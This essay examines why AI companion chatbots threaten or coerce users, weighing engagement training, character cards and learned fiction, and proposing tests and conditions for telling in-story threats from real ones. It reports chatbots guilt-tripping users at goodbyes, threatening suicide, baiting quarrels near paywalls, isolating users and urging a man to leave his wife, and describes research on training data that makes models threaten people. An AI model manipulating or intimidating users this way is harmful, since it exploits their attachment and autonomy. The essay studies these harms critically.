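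Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether such messages keep people using companions. One of the people interviewed by Chen and Hiniker had decided to delete Replika after her exams, and its farewell made her wonder whether she should. The woman whose companion threatened suicide is now afraid to try another AI relationship, so that threat probably lost the industry a customer. On Reddit, a participant in the Jessie study compared the chatbot's farewell to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. His remark suggests that a person's past can affect how they read such threats, and a fifteen-minute experiment with strangers averages over those differences.

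If attached users are the ones who stay, a model trained on engagement might learn to threaten only them, just as Williams and colleagues' models learned to single out the susceptible 2% of users. An experiment on the general population would then understate the reward for threats. Data on how long-standing users behave in the weeks after a companion threatens them would settle this, but nobody has published any.

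### Quarrels that lead to a paywall

Some companies can also profit from hostility more directly. The woman whose companion on BIMOBIMO blocked her during arguments told Chen and Hiniker that the app gave her a limited number of free messages a day. When she and the companion quarrelled, she used them up very quickly and then had to pay to continue making peace with him.

Chen and Hiniker treat this as an example of a relationship-based deceptive pattern. A deceptive pattern, or dark pattern, is an interface design that manipulates people into giving up money, time or data, such as a countdown timer that hurries them into buying something. A relationship-based one uses people's urge to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interests instead of their own. The idea is older than chatbots, and an early example is a cartoon character in a children's app who urges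 the child to make a purchase.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, lists seven kinds, drawing on the romance interviews, young people's ChatGPT logs, and test conversations with Character.AI characters. The quarrels belong to a kind called baiting, in which the chatbot invents an argument or accusation that draws the user in. Baiting works because people want to defend themselves against false charges and make up after a fight. Other kinds include asking the user for care, as a needy companion does, and isolating the user from other people. In one case, a companion offered to help plan a way to get the user's parents to leave town for a while.

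These patterns could also distort the signals that companies train on. One user described a companion who would suddenly beg, "Please don't forget me." The user disliked this and sometimes pressed "regenerate", but felt bad, as if they had erased what she said. Chai's second label counted every reply that the user didn't regenerate as satisfactory. If people feel too guilty to reject a plea, a company using that label will record the plea as satisfactory.

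The paywall case most clearly links a companion's hostility to a company's income, and it avoids the main weakness of the trade-off above. The company only needs the user to want to repair the relationship before her free messages run out, whether or not she enjoys the quarrel or stays longer than she planned.

But the case rests on one woman's account, and a message limit is an ordinary way to charge for an app. A long, happy conversation would also use up the free messages. Nothing in her account indicates that BIMOBIMO wrote the quarrels into the character or trained the model to start them. Calling them a deceptive pattern means that they serve the company's interests, but it doesn't establish where they came from. The companion may have learned to sulk from romance novels, but a company that earns money whenever he sulks has little financial reason to stop him.

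## Evidence that separates the three explanations

A companion that sulks on an app with a message limit fits all three explanations, as do most recorded cases. Better evidence comes from cases where the explanations lead to different predictions. If the pursuit of engagement causes threats, they should be rare in products that don't depend on long chats, and they should come mostly when a user is about to leave. If users and character writers ask for threats, gentle characters should rarely make them. If models learned threats from fiction, any company's chatbot could make them once the conversation starts to resemble a scene where a fictional character would.

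### Bing's "Sydney"

The best-known case from outside the companion industry involves a chatbot that Microsoft previewed in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours and published the transcript. The chatbot described dark fantasies, called itself Sydney, declared its love and told Roose to leave his wife. According to GeekWire, he was so unsettled that he couldn't sleep afterwards. Telling a man to leave his wife is coercive language but not a threat. The threats of blackmail that Shanahan and colleagues mention came from other users' reports.

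Microsoft gave its explanation that week in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also said that the model tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages, but that this took a lot of prompting and most people wouldn't run into it. The claim about tone is close to the demand explanation, since it makes the user responsible.

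The transcript supports Microsoft up to a point. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) is a literary analysis of how its plot develops from one message to the next. Bing began formally and referred to itself as software. Its language became emotional and almost childlike after Roose asked four questions that assumed it had feelings. Later he suggested that its makers were afraid it would become too powerful and betray them. It agreed and listed ways it could harm people. When it asked whether he trusted and liked it, he said he did, and the story turned from rebellion to love.

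*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) scored the complexity of the same conversation. The score spiked when Roose introduced the idea of a "shadow self", when he asked Sydney to embrace it, and when he encouraged Sydney to imagine destructive acts, so he clearly helped to write the dark part of the story.

Roose didn't ask for the love story, though, and Sydney kept returning to it when he tried to change the subject. When he asked for search mode and help buying a rake, the reply was professional again. The fiction explanation accounts for this part better, because declarations of love and machines that turn on their makers are both familiar plots, and his messages had started each one.

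Roine and colleagues instead argue that chatbots learned to use such plots through training aimed at maximising engagement. But their evidence is the wording of transcripts, which can't show how a company trained its model. Bing's preview had been open for little more than a week, so Microsoft had hardly had time to train the chatbot on how long its users stayed. Microsoft welcomed the engagement it saw and reported that 71% of users had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up. Yet it soon announced, in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, that it was limiting conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, which the maker of a companion app could hardly do.

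Bing's chatbot pressured a user to leave his wife without a companion business behind it, which counts against engagement as a necessary cause. But we can't tell from this case how much engagement adds on an app such as Talkie or Character.AI, and Bing ran on a model that is very old by current standards.

### Threats as a side effect of ordinary training

A chatbot might also become threatening because of training data that looks harmless, a cause that none of the three explanations covers. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for such data that changes a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. Threatening the user was one of the eight behaviours they looked for. They trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on each dataset of only about 150 questions and answers, and kept the datasets that made the target behaviour more common.

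They kept 6,575 datasets, with at least 517 for every behaviour. Of these datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models they tried. In a separate test, 21 machine-learning researchers read samples and guessed what each dataset would do. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The search was deliberate, so it doesn't measure how often companies do this by accident. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. They also tested single replies rather than long conversations. Still, training a companion on bland customer-service chats could make it threaten people slightly more often, and people reading the data probably wouldn't notice. Any experiment on the causes of threats has to account for this possibility.

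### Gentle characters under pressure

CompanionEval, the testing half of *CompanionSafe* (October 2026), is the largest recent test of companion characters. It covers the 13 kinds of harm in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, with 100 settings for each. For every setting, GPT-4o wrote a user, a companion to suit that user, and a situation that might bring out one harmful behaviour. Another model played the user. The model being tested received only the character card and the dialogue, so it wasn't told which behaviour was being tested.

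The researchers tested ten models on all 1,300 settings at four dialogue lengths. On average, the harmful behaviour appeared in 9.80% of dialogues at one turn, 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna produced it in 5.39% of dialogues and Qwen3-32B in 57.91%. The rate for MiniMax-M3, made by the company behind Talkie, rose from 2.63% at one turn to 18.45% at seven.

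This looks like the character drift that Lu and colleagues measured, but a longer conversation also gives a companion more chances to fail. The researchers recorded when each seven-turn dialogue first went wrong, which makes it possible to estimate the risk per reply.

| Reply | First failures, as a share of all seven-turn dialogues | Risk per reply, among dialogues still safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | about 5% |
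| 2–3 | 11.3% | about 6% |
| 4–5 | 7.8% | about 5% |
| 6–7 | 4.5% | about 3% |

The risk rises a little and then falls. Part of the fall must come from the weakest models and most provocative settings failing early, which leaves the sturdier ones. The figures are compatible with some drift, but can be explained without it.

They aren't everyday rates either. The researchers instructed the simulated user to keep up the pressure when the companion deflected or tried to calm things down, and they chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to play the user because it provoked the most failures. On a smaller set of 130 settings and three tested models, the failure rate ranged from 5.13% with GPT-4o mini as the user to 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The companions and their cards were the same each time, so changing the user multiplied the failure rate by more than three and a half. This is good evidence for the demand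 explanation's claim that users can draw out harmful replies, although these simulated users were built to do so.

Most of the harms weren't threats. The 13 categories include misinformation, hate speech and infidelity, in which a companion admits to feelings for somebody else. The researchers point out that the five safest models did worse on four relationship harms (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) than on the other nine categories, which include physical aggression, averaging 9.54% compared with 6.37%. But infidelity alone averaged 18.6%. Without it, the other three relationship harms average about 6.5%, almost the same as the nine. Safe general-purpose models seem especially prone to infidelity, but not to controlling people.

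In one published example, a gentle character passes a hard version of the goodbye test. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite plays Jordan, a calm bartender whose customer wants to pay and walk home alone. In five consecutive messages, the customer accuses Jordan of planning to keep them there. He hands over the bill and lets them go every time, ending with "Door's all yours." If models continued whatever drama was on the page, so much talk of blocked doors might have led him to block one. This single example, which the researchers selected, counts a little against the simplest form of the fiction explanation.

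CompanionEval doesn't yet show how often gentle characters make threats. GPT-4o's instructions for writing the character cards allowed a "possessive lover" and a "dangerous but attractive figure" alongside mentors and friends, and the results don't separate these types. Researchers could sort the cards for the control and physical aggression settings into gentle and possessive characters, then compare the failures. Each of these settings has about 4,000 dialogues across ten models and four dialogue lengths, which is probably enough to see a large difference.

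### How anxious models are without a character

Researchers can also test a model for possessiveness without giving it a character to play. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 models a 36-item questionnaire that psychologists use to study adults' close relationships. Half the items measure anxiety about rejection or abandonment, and half measure discomfort with closeness. Each model completed the questionnaire ten times. Scores run from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted anything above 4 as high.

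Twenty-six models were "secure", with low scores on both anxiety and avoidance. Six were "preoccupied", meaning anxious about abandonment but comfortable with closeness, as one would expect of a clingy partner. None avoided closeness. The six included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3, but their anxiety scores were only 4.1 to 4.7, and two of the secure models scored exactly 4.0. The division between the two groups therefore matters less than the overall finding that no model is very anxious by default.

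Instructions changed the scores far more than the choice of model did. Anxiety scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.7 across all 32 models. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to be preoccupied raised its score from 4.7 to 6.9, and telling it to be dismissive lowered it to 1.8. If threats behave like questionnaire answers, the character card should matter more than the underlying model, as the demand explanation predicts. But a questionnaire measures a model's statements about relationships, and a model can describe itself as afraid of abandonment without threatening anyone who leaves.

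Zhou and colleagues also had models talk to each other as friends or couples and rate the experience. The anxious versions kept conversations going longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 8.4 turns normally and 10.4 when told to be preoccupied. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 9.3 turns in its ordinary, slightly anxious state and 8.7 when told to be secure. Partners were more willing to go on talking to the anxious DeepSeek than to the ordinary one, but they preferred the secure GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that rewarded long conversations would therefore favour the anxious version of both models, while one that rewarded good user ratings would favour it only for DeepSeek. This supports the engagement explanation for clinginess, but only weakly, because the users were also language models.

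### Whether threats cluster at goodbyes

Goodbyes should separate the explanations well, because they are when a company stands to lose the user's attention. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues found frequent manipulation at goodbyes but tested no other moments. A companion that responds to one goodbye in twenty by grabbing the user in the role-play might do so just as often when the user mentions a friend or criticises it. Without a rate for those moments, nobody can say that the behaviour is more common at goodbyes.

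In Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion threatened suicide at a break-up, but it also ordered the user to change clothes before a party. In another case, Replika shot a user's character who had fallen over. These cases show that coercion and violence also occur when users aren't trying to leave, though users chose which incidents to report.

Even a clear cluster of threats around goodbyes would be hard to interpret, since partings are dramatic in fiction too. A better test would compare how companions respond when the user says they are closing the app and when the user's character walks out of the room but the user obviously means to keep writing. Both look like the same scene in a novel, so a model that learned from fiction should resist both. Resisting the fictional exit wouldn't raise an engagement score, because the user was going to send another message anyway. If companions resist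 real exits much more than fictional ones, training for engagement is the more likely cause.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the manipulative replies are the apps' default behaviour rather than the product of a long relationship, because they came after only four exchanges. That seems right, but a default can come from a character card or from fiction as easily as from a reward for engagement.

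### Whether threats follow the business model

Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps in the audit, even though it has described in the most detail how it selects replies to keep users chatting. This is evidence against engagement training as the main cause, because Chai should then have had a high rate. Advertising doesn't explain the differences between the apps either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts at the time, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates and Chai had the lowest.

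This counts against the engagement explanation but doesn't refute it. Chai published its method in 2023 and may have changed it by the time of the audit. A company that tracks whether users come back the next month also has reason to remove replies that annoy them, so better engagement training could produce a low rate. But this defence would let the explanation fit either a high rate or a low one.

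Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for the idea that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras. But it also offers a "wellness buddy", a character that hardly anyone would write as physically restraining people. Flourish differs from the other apps in its business, its character and probably its instructions, so the lack of manipulative replies fits the demand explanation about as well.

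The apps are hard to compare because, on three of them, the researchers used whichever popular characters were on the screen. If Talkie was showing more jealous boyfriends that week and Character.AI more schoolfriends, the difference between the apps would reflect their users' taste. The researchers also reached Chai and Flourish through programming interfaces, which may not behave exactly like the apps. In a fairer audit, researchers would write one gentle character and one possessive one, then test both on every app that accepts them.

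### An experiment that would separate them

Audits can only compare finished products, which differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Researchers could instead take one openly available model and change one thing at a time.

The laboratory would train half the copies of the model on role-play fiction and the other half on the same amount of ordinary conversation. Half of each group would then get further training that rewards replies after which users keep chatting. The rest would get the same amount of training with a reward for good writing, so that any difference comes from what the training rewards. The laboratory would test each of the four resulting kinds of model with gentle and possessive character cards, giving eight combinations.

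The simulated users should be polite and apply no pressure, unlike those in CompanionEval. They would say a real goodbye, leave the room in the story, mention a friend, or say something unremarkable. Judges would count threats separately from guilt trips and hooks.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Gentle characters threaten more after fiction training, with no engagement reward | Role-play fiction is enough to cause threats |
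| Possessive characters threaten and gentle ones don't, whatever the training | The card decides, as the demand explanation holds |
| The engagement reward increases threats even without role-play fiction, mostly at real exits | Engagement training causes threats |
| The reward increases threats only in models trained on fiction | Fiction supplies the threats and engagement selects them |
| The reward increases hooks but not threats | Engagement explains manipulation and something else explains threats |

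The last two rows seem most likely, given how Chai's method works and how people responded to Jessie. Several rows could be true at once.

The testing would require few resources. To reliably tell a threat rate of 1% from one of 2%, the laboratory would need about 2,300 goodbyes for each combination, or about 18,500 in all. The training would be harder. Ye and colleagues' results show that a side effect may vanish when the same training is repeated, so the laboratory would have to train each kind of model several times and check that the threats recur. It should also use more than one set of ordinary conversations, in case one of them makes models hostile.

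The design has one weakness that more repetitions wouldn't fix. Any openly available model has already been trained on novels, so leaving out the role-play fiction only removes later exposure to similar stories. If that made no difference, the novels might still be responsible. Ruling them out would mean training a model from scratch on text that excludes them, as Tice and colleagues did with writing about AI. That would be expensive, and a model trained without love stories might make such a poor companion that the comparison would mean little.

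Testing the engagement-reward explanation also requires data on real people. Researchers shouldn't need to expose anyone to new threats, since existing chats already show whether users replied after one. Gosling and Dale's PIPPA collection could support a rough test, but it can't show whether a user came back a month later.

### Records that companies already hold

A company that chooses among candidate replies, as Chai did, could settle some of this without training anything if it kept the rejected candidates. It could compare the share of threats among all candidate replies to users' goodbyes with the share among the replies it sent. If 1% of the candidates are threats but 4% of the sent replies are, the scoring is making threats about four times as common. If the two shares are equal, choosing for engagement isn't making threats more common at that stage, though earlier training might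 still have done so.

Complete character cards would help test the demand explanation. Character.AI can read even the definitions that writers hide from users, so it could check how many threats came from characters whose cards mention jealousy or violence. It could also check whether the user had asked for a jealous or violent scene earlier in the conversation.

Dated records of model changes would help test all three explanations. When a company adds role-play data or changes what its training rewards, thousands of existing characters start running on the new model with the same character cards. A jump in threats from gentle characters that week would point to the training as the cause. The comparison works best if the company changed only one thing, which may be rare among companies that release new models every few days.

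## Telling a threat in a story from a threat to the reader

Company records could show where a threat came from, but not whether the reader took it as part of a game. Someone may want a mafia boss character to say "You're not leaving this house," but the same line may frighten a person who was trying to say good night. The difference must therefore be in the context.

### The case for leaving frightening stories alone

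Adults read about murderers and kidnappers for pleasure, and a threat in a thriller isn't a threat to its readers. Dangerous lovers are also popular on Character.AI, and people who choose one usually know what to expect. Kieserman and colleagues point out that the most popular characters set up particular situations, much narrower than the long, partner-like relationships legislators tend to have in mind. In one, the mafia is holding the user over a debt. Someone can play that for an evening, as they might watch a film, without having a relationship with the character.

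A chatbot can't carry out most of its threats. An ordinary companion chatbot can send messages, stop sending them and, on some apps, block the user. It can't lock a door or hurt anyone physically, and an adult who knows this can close the app at any time.

Removing every threat would rule out ghost stories, crime fiction and much of romance. Filters also tend to remove more than they should. One Character.AI user complained that the app was blocking even cuddling and kissing. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that some people use role-play to explore stigmatised interests in private, and warn that heavy restrictions may push users towards less regulated sites.

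### The case that the fear is real

Unlike a novel, a companion speaks to "you", answers what you have just typed, and has no fixed ending after which the villain is gone. Some companions also deny that they are fictional. One told a participant in Chen and Hiniker's study that its existence "was simply the truth". Another recommended a restaurant near where a user was travelling. She found it and asked how he knew about it, and he said he had eaten there on a business trip. She knew he had made this up. A third participant was less sure about hers. He had promised to find her if he ever came into the real world, and she concluded that he probably did love her.

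Some people don't regard their relationship with a chatbot as fiction, and someone who thinks their partner has a self won't read its threat of suicide as part of a story. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied relationships with general-purpose chatbots, which it distinguishes from deliberate role-play. It drew on 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13. The communities asked the researchers not to say "users", because the word seemed to make their experiences less valid. Participants disagreed about how far their companions could act on their own intentions. They found changes by the technology companies more disruptive to the relationship than the opinions of friends or the public, which suggests how much some of them had invested in it.

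People also give in to companions. One woman, for example, passed her boyfriend off as a friend to calm a jealous character. The harm in such cases doesn't depend on whether the chatbot could have carried out a threat.

### What is known about the effects

The most direct evidence of fear comes from the Replika reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues collected. One reviewer reported many panic attacks and sleepless nights because Replika had said it would chase them. Another had hoped the app would help with anxiety, but found it so creepy that they called the experience traumatising and cried while writing the review. In 24 reviews, people who had wanted emotional support said Replika's sexual behaviour got in the way. These reviews are good evidence that a companion's words can cause distress, since the reviewers describe both what it said and how they reacted, but they can't show how often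 this happens.

Some of those reviewers believed that employees were typing the messages, and one was convinced that a man behind the chatbot had watched them through their camera. A reader who thinks a stranger wrote a character's threat can take it as a threat to themselves rather than as part of the story.

There is more evidence on dependence, but it is less specific. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, searched 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 interactions with companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles and looked for signs of behavioural addiction. They linked soulmate companions with emotional support, but also with manipulation, distress and strong attachment. Coaches and guardians were associated with disruption to users' lives more often than soulmates were, at 25% and 19% respectively.

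Agarwal and colleagues inferred all of this from what people chose to post. On r/CharacterAI they also sampled only posts with a popularity score above 25, which probably favours dramatic stories. Their results describe dependence on companions in general, not the effects of threats. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which relationships with AI companions took time and energy away from other people for some groups. Random assignment makes that trial much better evidence of cause, but its results don't show the effects of threats either.

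Dependence on a companion is relevant to threats mainly because it makes leaving harder. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to give up the app Kindroid but couldn't stick to the decision because his companions seemed so lifelike. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that people who rely on a companion for support may put up with behaviour that makes them uncomfortable. That is plausible, though the reviews they studied can't show how many people stayed for this reason.

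The evidence on people who have lived through abuse consists of conflicting individual accounts. One Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study found a chatbot's description of sexual coercion triggering. The user who rehearsed old mental health crises with chatbots called this an important part of their recovery and said it helped them find better strategies for real life. This one person's report is the best evidence of benefit from deliberately playing difficult scenes. None of these studies compares survivors with other users, so we can't tell whether frightening role-play helps or hurts survivors more often.

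The two accounts are compatible, though. The person who benefited had chosen the situation and felt in control of it, while the other had come across the scene unexpectedly. If choice and control explain the difference, the same text could help one survivor and harm another.

There is even less evidence about minors. In reviews by 21 users who identified themselves as minors, Namvarpour and colleagues found that disgust was common and fear less so. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* raises the longer-term worry that teenagers may learn and rehearse what to expect from intimacy through these characters. Nobody has yet shown that a possessive chatbot makes a teenager more tolerant of a possessive partner, but waiting for proof would mean letting many teenagers rehearse these expectations in the meantime. As an example of how much a character can matter, the study reports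 that one user said a companion character was dead for them after a model update changed its personality.

### Fear without belief

The woman whose companion threatened suicide knew it wasn't a real person, yet it scared her a lot. Philosophers have argued about a similar puzzle for decades. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* states it as three claims that seem true but can't all be:

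- To be moved by what happens to someone, we must believe that they exist.
- When we knowingly read fiction, we don't believe that the characters exist.
- Fictional characters move us anyway.

Colin Radford, who started the modern debate in 1975, concluded that our emotions about fiction are irrational. Kendall Walton questioned whether they are the emotions they seem to be. He imagined a cinema-goer named Charles who watches a green slime ooze towards the camera. Charles's reaction feels much like fear, but Walton called it "quasi-fear" because it comes from knowing that the slime threatens him in a game of make-believe. He compared Charles to a child who runs away screaming when his father pretends to be a monster, then comes straight back for more.

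Other philosophers, including Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll, reject the first claim. They defend the thought theory, which holds that vividly imagining something can be enough to cause genuine fear. Carroll objected that people ought to be able to stop pretending at will, but a horror film can overwhelm a viewer who would rather not be frightened. More recently, *On Charles's "Quasi-Fear"* (Jakha, 2025) defends the thought theory against Walton.

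On either account, people can feel frightened without believing they are in danger, so a racing heart doesn't show that a threat extends beyond the story. A companion's words can also frighten someone who knows it is software.

People's actions are more informative. Radford observed that nobody in a theatre tries to rescue a character under attack. Role-players do respond to a threat, but normally within the story, for example by typing that their character runs for the stairs. A user who loses sleep or passes off a boyfriend as a friend is responding outside the story.

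Coming back, as Walton's child does, may be another sign that a threat is only part of the story, but it is less reliable with AI companions. The child comes back because the game is fun and could just as easily do something else. A lonely user may come back to a frightening companion because they have nobody else to talk to.

Fiction can also leave people afraid of something real. Walton accepted that a child who sees the slime film might begin to wonder whether such creatures exist and have nightmares about them. The suicide threat may have worked in a similar way. The woman said the subject itself was triggering, so part of her fear may have been of suicide rather than of the character. An app can't remove that kind of fear by reminding users that the character is fictional.

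### Pretending to threaten

The philosopher John Searle analysed fiction in terms of what speakers do with words, such as asserting, promising or giving orders. *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975) compares a newspaper report with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden. The reporter is committed to the truth of her sentences and should have evidence for them, while Murdoch has no such commitments, even though her words have their ordinary meanings. She is pretending to make assertions, without intending to deceive anyone, and conventions that readers understand suspend the usual commitments.

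Searle argued that the author's intention makes a text fiction, and that no property of the text itself identifies it as fiction. This makes it hard to recognise in-story threats by their wording. Asterisks and quotation marks show that a companion is writing in the style of a scene, but it can write that way when there is no scene.

The distinction between a threat in a story and a real one is also hard to apply to the companion, because pretending requires intent and philosophers dispute whether a language model intends anything. Searle compared writing a play to writing a recipe, because the script tells actors how to pretend. A character card gives a model similar instructions, but actors know they are performing and a model may not. If a model has no intentions, its threats are neither sincere nor pretended, and the user is the only participant who is certainly able to pretend.

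The best way to tell the two apart is therefore to look at what the user understands. This goes further than Searle, who thought the author decides whether a text is fiction. But he also described a kind of contract between author and reader about how far a story's conventions reach, and in role-play the reader writes half the text. He noted, too, that fiction would look like lying to anyone who didn't understand its conventions. The reviewers who thought employees were typing Replika's messages were in roughly that position, and a young child might be too.

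Two of his other observations help show where a story stops. The first is that a person who pretends to hit someone really does swing an arm. In the same way, a companion that pretends to bar the door really does send a message. If the message arrives at midnight or keeps someone typing when they wanted to stop, that effect is real even though the door is fictional.

Stories also contain claims about the real world, which Searle identified by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch made no mistake if her lieutenant never existed, but Arthur Conan Doyle would have made one if he had sent Sherlock Holmes across London by an impossible route. A similar test works for threats. A vampire's threat to burn down the user's castle makes no claim about the real world, because the castle doesn't exist. But if a companion says it is watching through the camera or knows whom the user is visiting,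 that statement is true or false of the user's own life, and the conventions of the story no longer apply to it.

### The law on true threats

American courts have had to draw a comparable line for speech between people. The First Amendment protects a lot of frightening speech, but not "true threats" of violence. The Supreme Court's main recent decision on true threats is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which Howe recounts in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*. Billy Counterman sent Facebook messages to the singer Coles Whalen for years, and whenever she blocked him he opened a new account. In some messages he mentioned having seen her in person, and in some he suggested that she should die. Whalen cancelled performances, began carrying a gun and eventually left the state.

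A Colorado court convicted Counterman of stalking after asking whether a reasonable person would find his messages threatening. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction by seven votes to two, because prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he knew others could take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the recipient's perception determines whether something is a threat. The recklessness requirement protects lawful speech, since people might keep quiet if an innocent misjudgement could send them to prison.

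That requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial risk, and nobody knows how to prove that a language model was conscious of anything. Questioning the chatbot wouldn't help, because a companion playing a cruel character may answer in character that it knew exactly how frightened the user would be. Under a strict reading of the test, software could send Whalen the same messages without making a true threat.

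The state-of-mind test suits cases where one person chooses words and sends them to another. With an AI companion, a court could look for the state of mind in a person instead of the companion, but the knowledge is spread among several people. The writer of the character card may have wanted a possessive character for willing players, without knowing who would talk to it. The company may know from complaints that its companions sometimes frighten people, but nobody there reads the messages before they go out.

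Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, would have asked how a reasonable listener who knew the "entire factual context" would understand the words. This test suits chatbots better because it doesn't require the speaker to have a mental state. The context would include the character card, the earlier conversation and whether the user had been trying to leave. But a true threat must also express an intention to commit unlawful violence, and a reasonable listener knows that a companion app can't attack anyone. Under Barrett's test, a companion that threatened to kill itself at a break-up would therefore not be making a true threat, and one that sent jealous notifications probably wouldn't be either.

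The facts of the case are more useful here than either test. Counterman kept messaging Whalen after she had tried to stop him, and his messages referred to her real movements. Both behaviors would be warning signs in an AI companion, whatever anyone believes about its state of mind.

### Safewords and stopping tools

People who act out frightening scenes together have long needed a way to tell a character's protest from a player's. In sexual role-play, partners often agree on a safeword that ends the scene immediately. They choose a word that wouldn't otherwise come up, so a character can beg for mercy while the person playing them can still stop the scene. Some use traffic-light colours, with "yellow" for slowing down and "red" for stopping.

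Tabletop role-playing games, such as Dungeons & Dragons, raise the same difficulty in a group. Players improvise a story together, and one may introduce something that upsets another. The best-known remedy is the X-Card, devised by the game designer John Stavropoulos. The group puts a card marked with an X on the table, and anyone can tap it or hold it up. The others then drop or change whatever was happening, and the player doesn't have to explain why.

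Other tools are used before a scene starts or give players more ways to change it. With "lines and veils", the group agrees in advance on lines, which are subjects that will never appear, and veils, which may happen in the story but only out of sight. Script Change lets players pause, rewind or skip ahead, as with a video player. Many groups also follow an open-door rule that lets anyone leave the table at any time without giving a reason.

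All of these tools separate what a character wants from what the player wants. A companion that treats every message as the next line of the story can't do this. This may be one reason why typing "stop" failed for some Replika users, who had no agreed way of showing that the word came from them and not their character. The tools also rely on other players noticing when somebody goes quiet or looks distressed, while a chatbot usually has only the text.

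On the fan-fiction website Archive of Our Own, writers label stories with tags and warnings so that readers can avoid subjects they dislike. Kieserman and colleagues suggest something similar for Character.AI, but they caution that users may overlook warnings and that research on whether warnings reduce harm is at an early stage. Chatbots are also harder to label because the model writes its replies during the conversation, so a tag can describe the character card but not the messages that follow.

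### Four conditions for an in-story threat

These arguments suggest some working conditions. A threat belongs to the story if all of the following are true:

- The user has accepted this kind of scene and knew roughly what it would involve.
- The user can stop the scene at once, and it stays stopped.
- The companion doesn't resist when the user wants to leave the app.
- The threat doesn't use real facts or real people from the user's life, and it doesn't reach them outside the session.

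A threat that fails any of these tests should count as aimed at the user. This rests on the judgement that leaving a frightened person to deal with intimidation alone is worse than annoying someone by interrupting a story unnecessarily.

Acceptance matters because only the user can be relied on to know that they are pretending. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend affirmative consent as a model for companions, which means waiting for a yes instead of continuing until the user says no. A user who chooses a "protective" partner hasn't agreed to a story in which that partner locks them in a cellar. The acceptance also has to be recent, since a user who enjoyed a kidnapping plot in March may not want anything like it in June.

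Relying on that acceptance is reasonable only if the user can stop the role-play, because nobody can foresee every turn in an improvised story. The stop also has to last, since some companions apologised for their advances and then resumed them.

Leaving has its own condition because the user really does it, even during a story. A character can block a fictional door for as long as the user enjoys it, but a user who has to argue with the character before going to bed is no longer playing. Chen and Hiniker likewise recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. The last condition comes from Searle's point about mistakes and the facts of Counterman's case.

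Signs that the user is a child or in crisis override all of this. A child may not understand what they are agreeing to. Someone who is thinking about suicide may have chosen the scene for reasons that make it dangerous, so the companion should drop the threat even if the user asked for it. One message often won't reveal a crisis. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) argues that harm from companions builds up over many turns, and that researchers should therefore study what the user discloses together with how the chatbot responds. A threat that seems harmless by itself may be dangerous if the user has spent the past hour describing despair.

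### Five cases

The table applies the conditions to five cases, all involving adults who show no sign of crisis. The entries for the mafia romance and the villain assume that the app follows the user's instructions.

| Case | Accepted this kind of scene | Can stop it | Free to leave | Stays in the story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen mafia romance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In-story |
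| An arm grabbed at logout | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Aimed at the user |
| A suicide threat at a break-up | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Aimed at the user |
| A jealous notification | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Aimed at the user |
| A villain's threat to another character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In-story |

In a mafia romance, a user picks a crime boss character whose greeting makes clear that she is his prisoner. He warns her never to try the door, she tries it, and he catches her. She knowingly chose this scenario, so the threat is part of the story. That would change if he ignored her when she stepped out of character to stop him, or if he threatened her sister, using the sister's real name. It would also be less clear if the greeting had been charming and the character's creator had hidden the captivity in the part of the character card that users can't see.

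In the farewell experiment, Jessie's reply described grabbing the user's arm to resist a real goodbye, and the user hadn't agreed to a scene. The same grab would be fine if the user's character were walking out of a room and the user meant to keep writing. The harm in the experiment was probably slight, since users could still press a button and leave, but these conditions show whom a threat is aimed at, not how serious it is.

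The woman thought she had chosen a gentleman, but when she decided to leave, he threatened a suicide that would be her fault. She really wanted the relationship to end, and nothing suggests that she was trying out a plot, even though she broke up with him in conversation, as a character would. The same threat could be acceptable if a different user had set out to write a tragedy and asked for this scene. Even then, the company might be wise to interrupt it, because someone who asks for a story about suicide may have suicidal feelings they haven't told anyone about.

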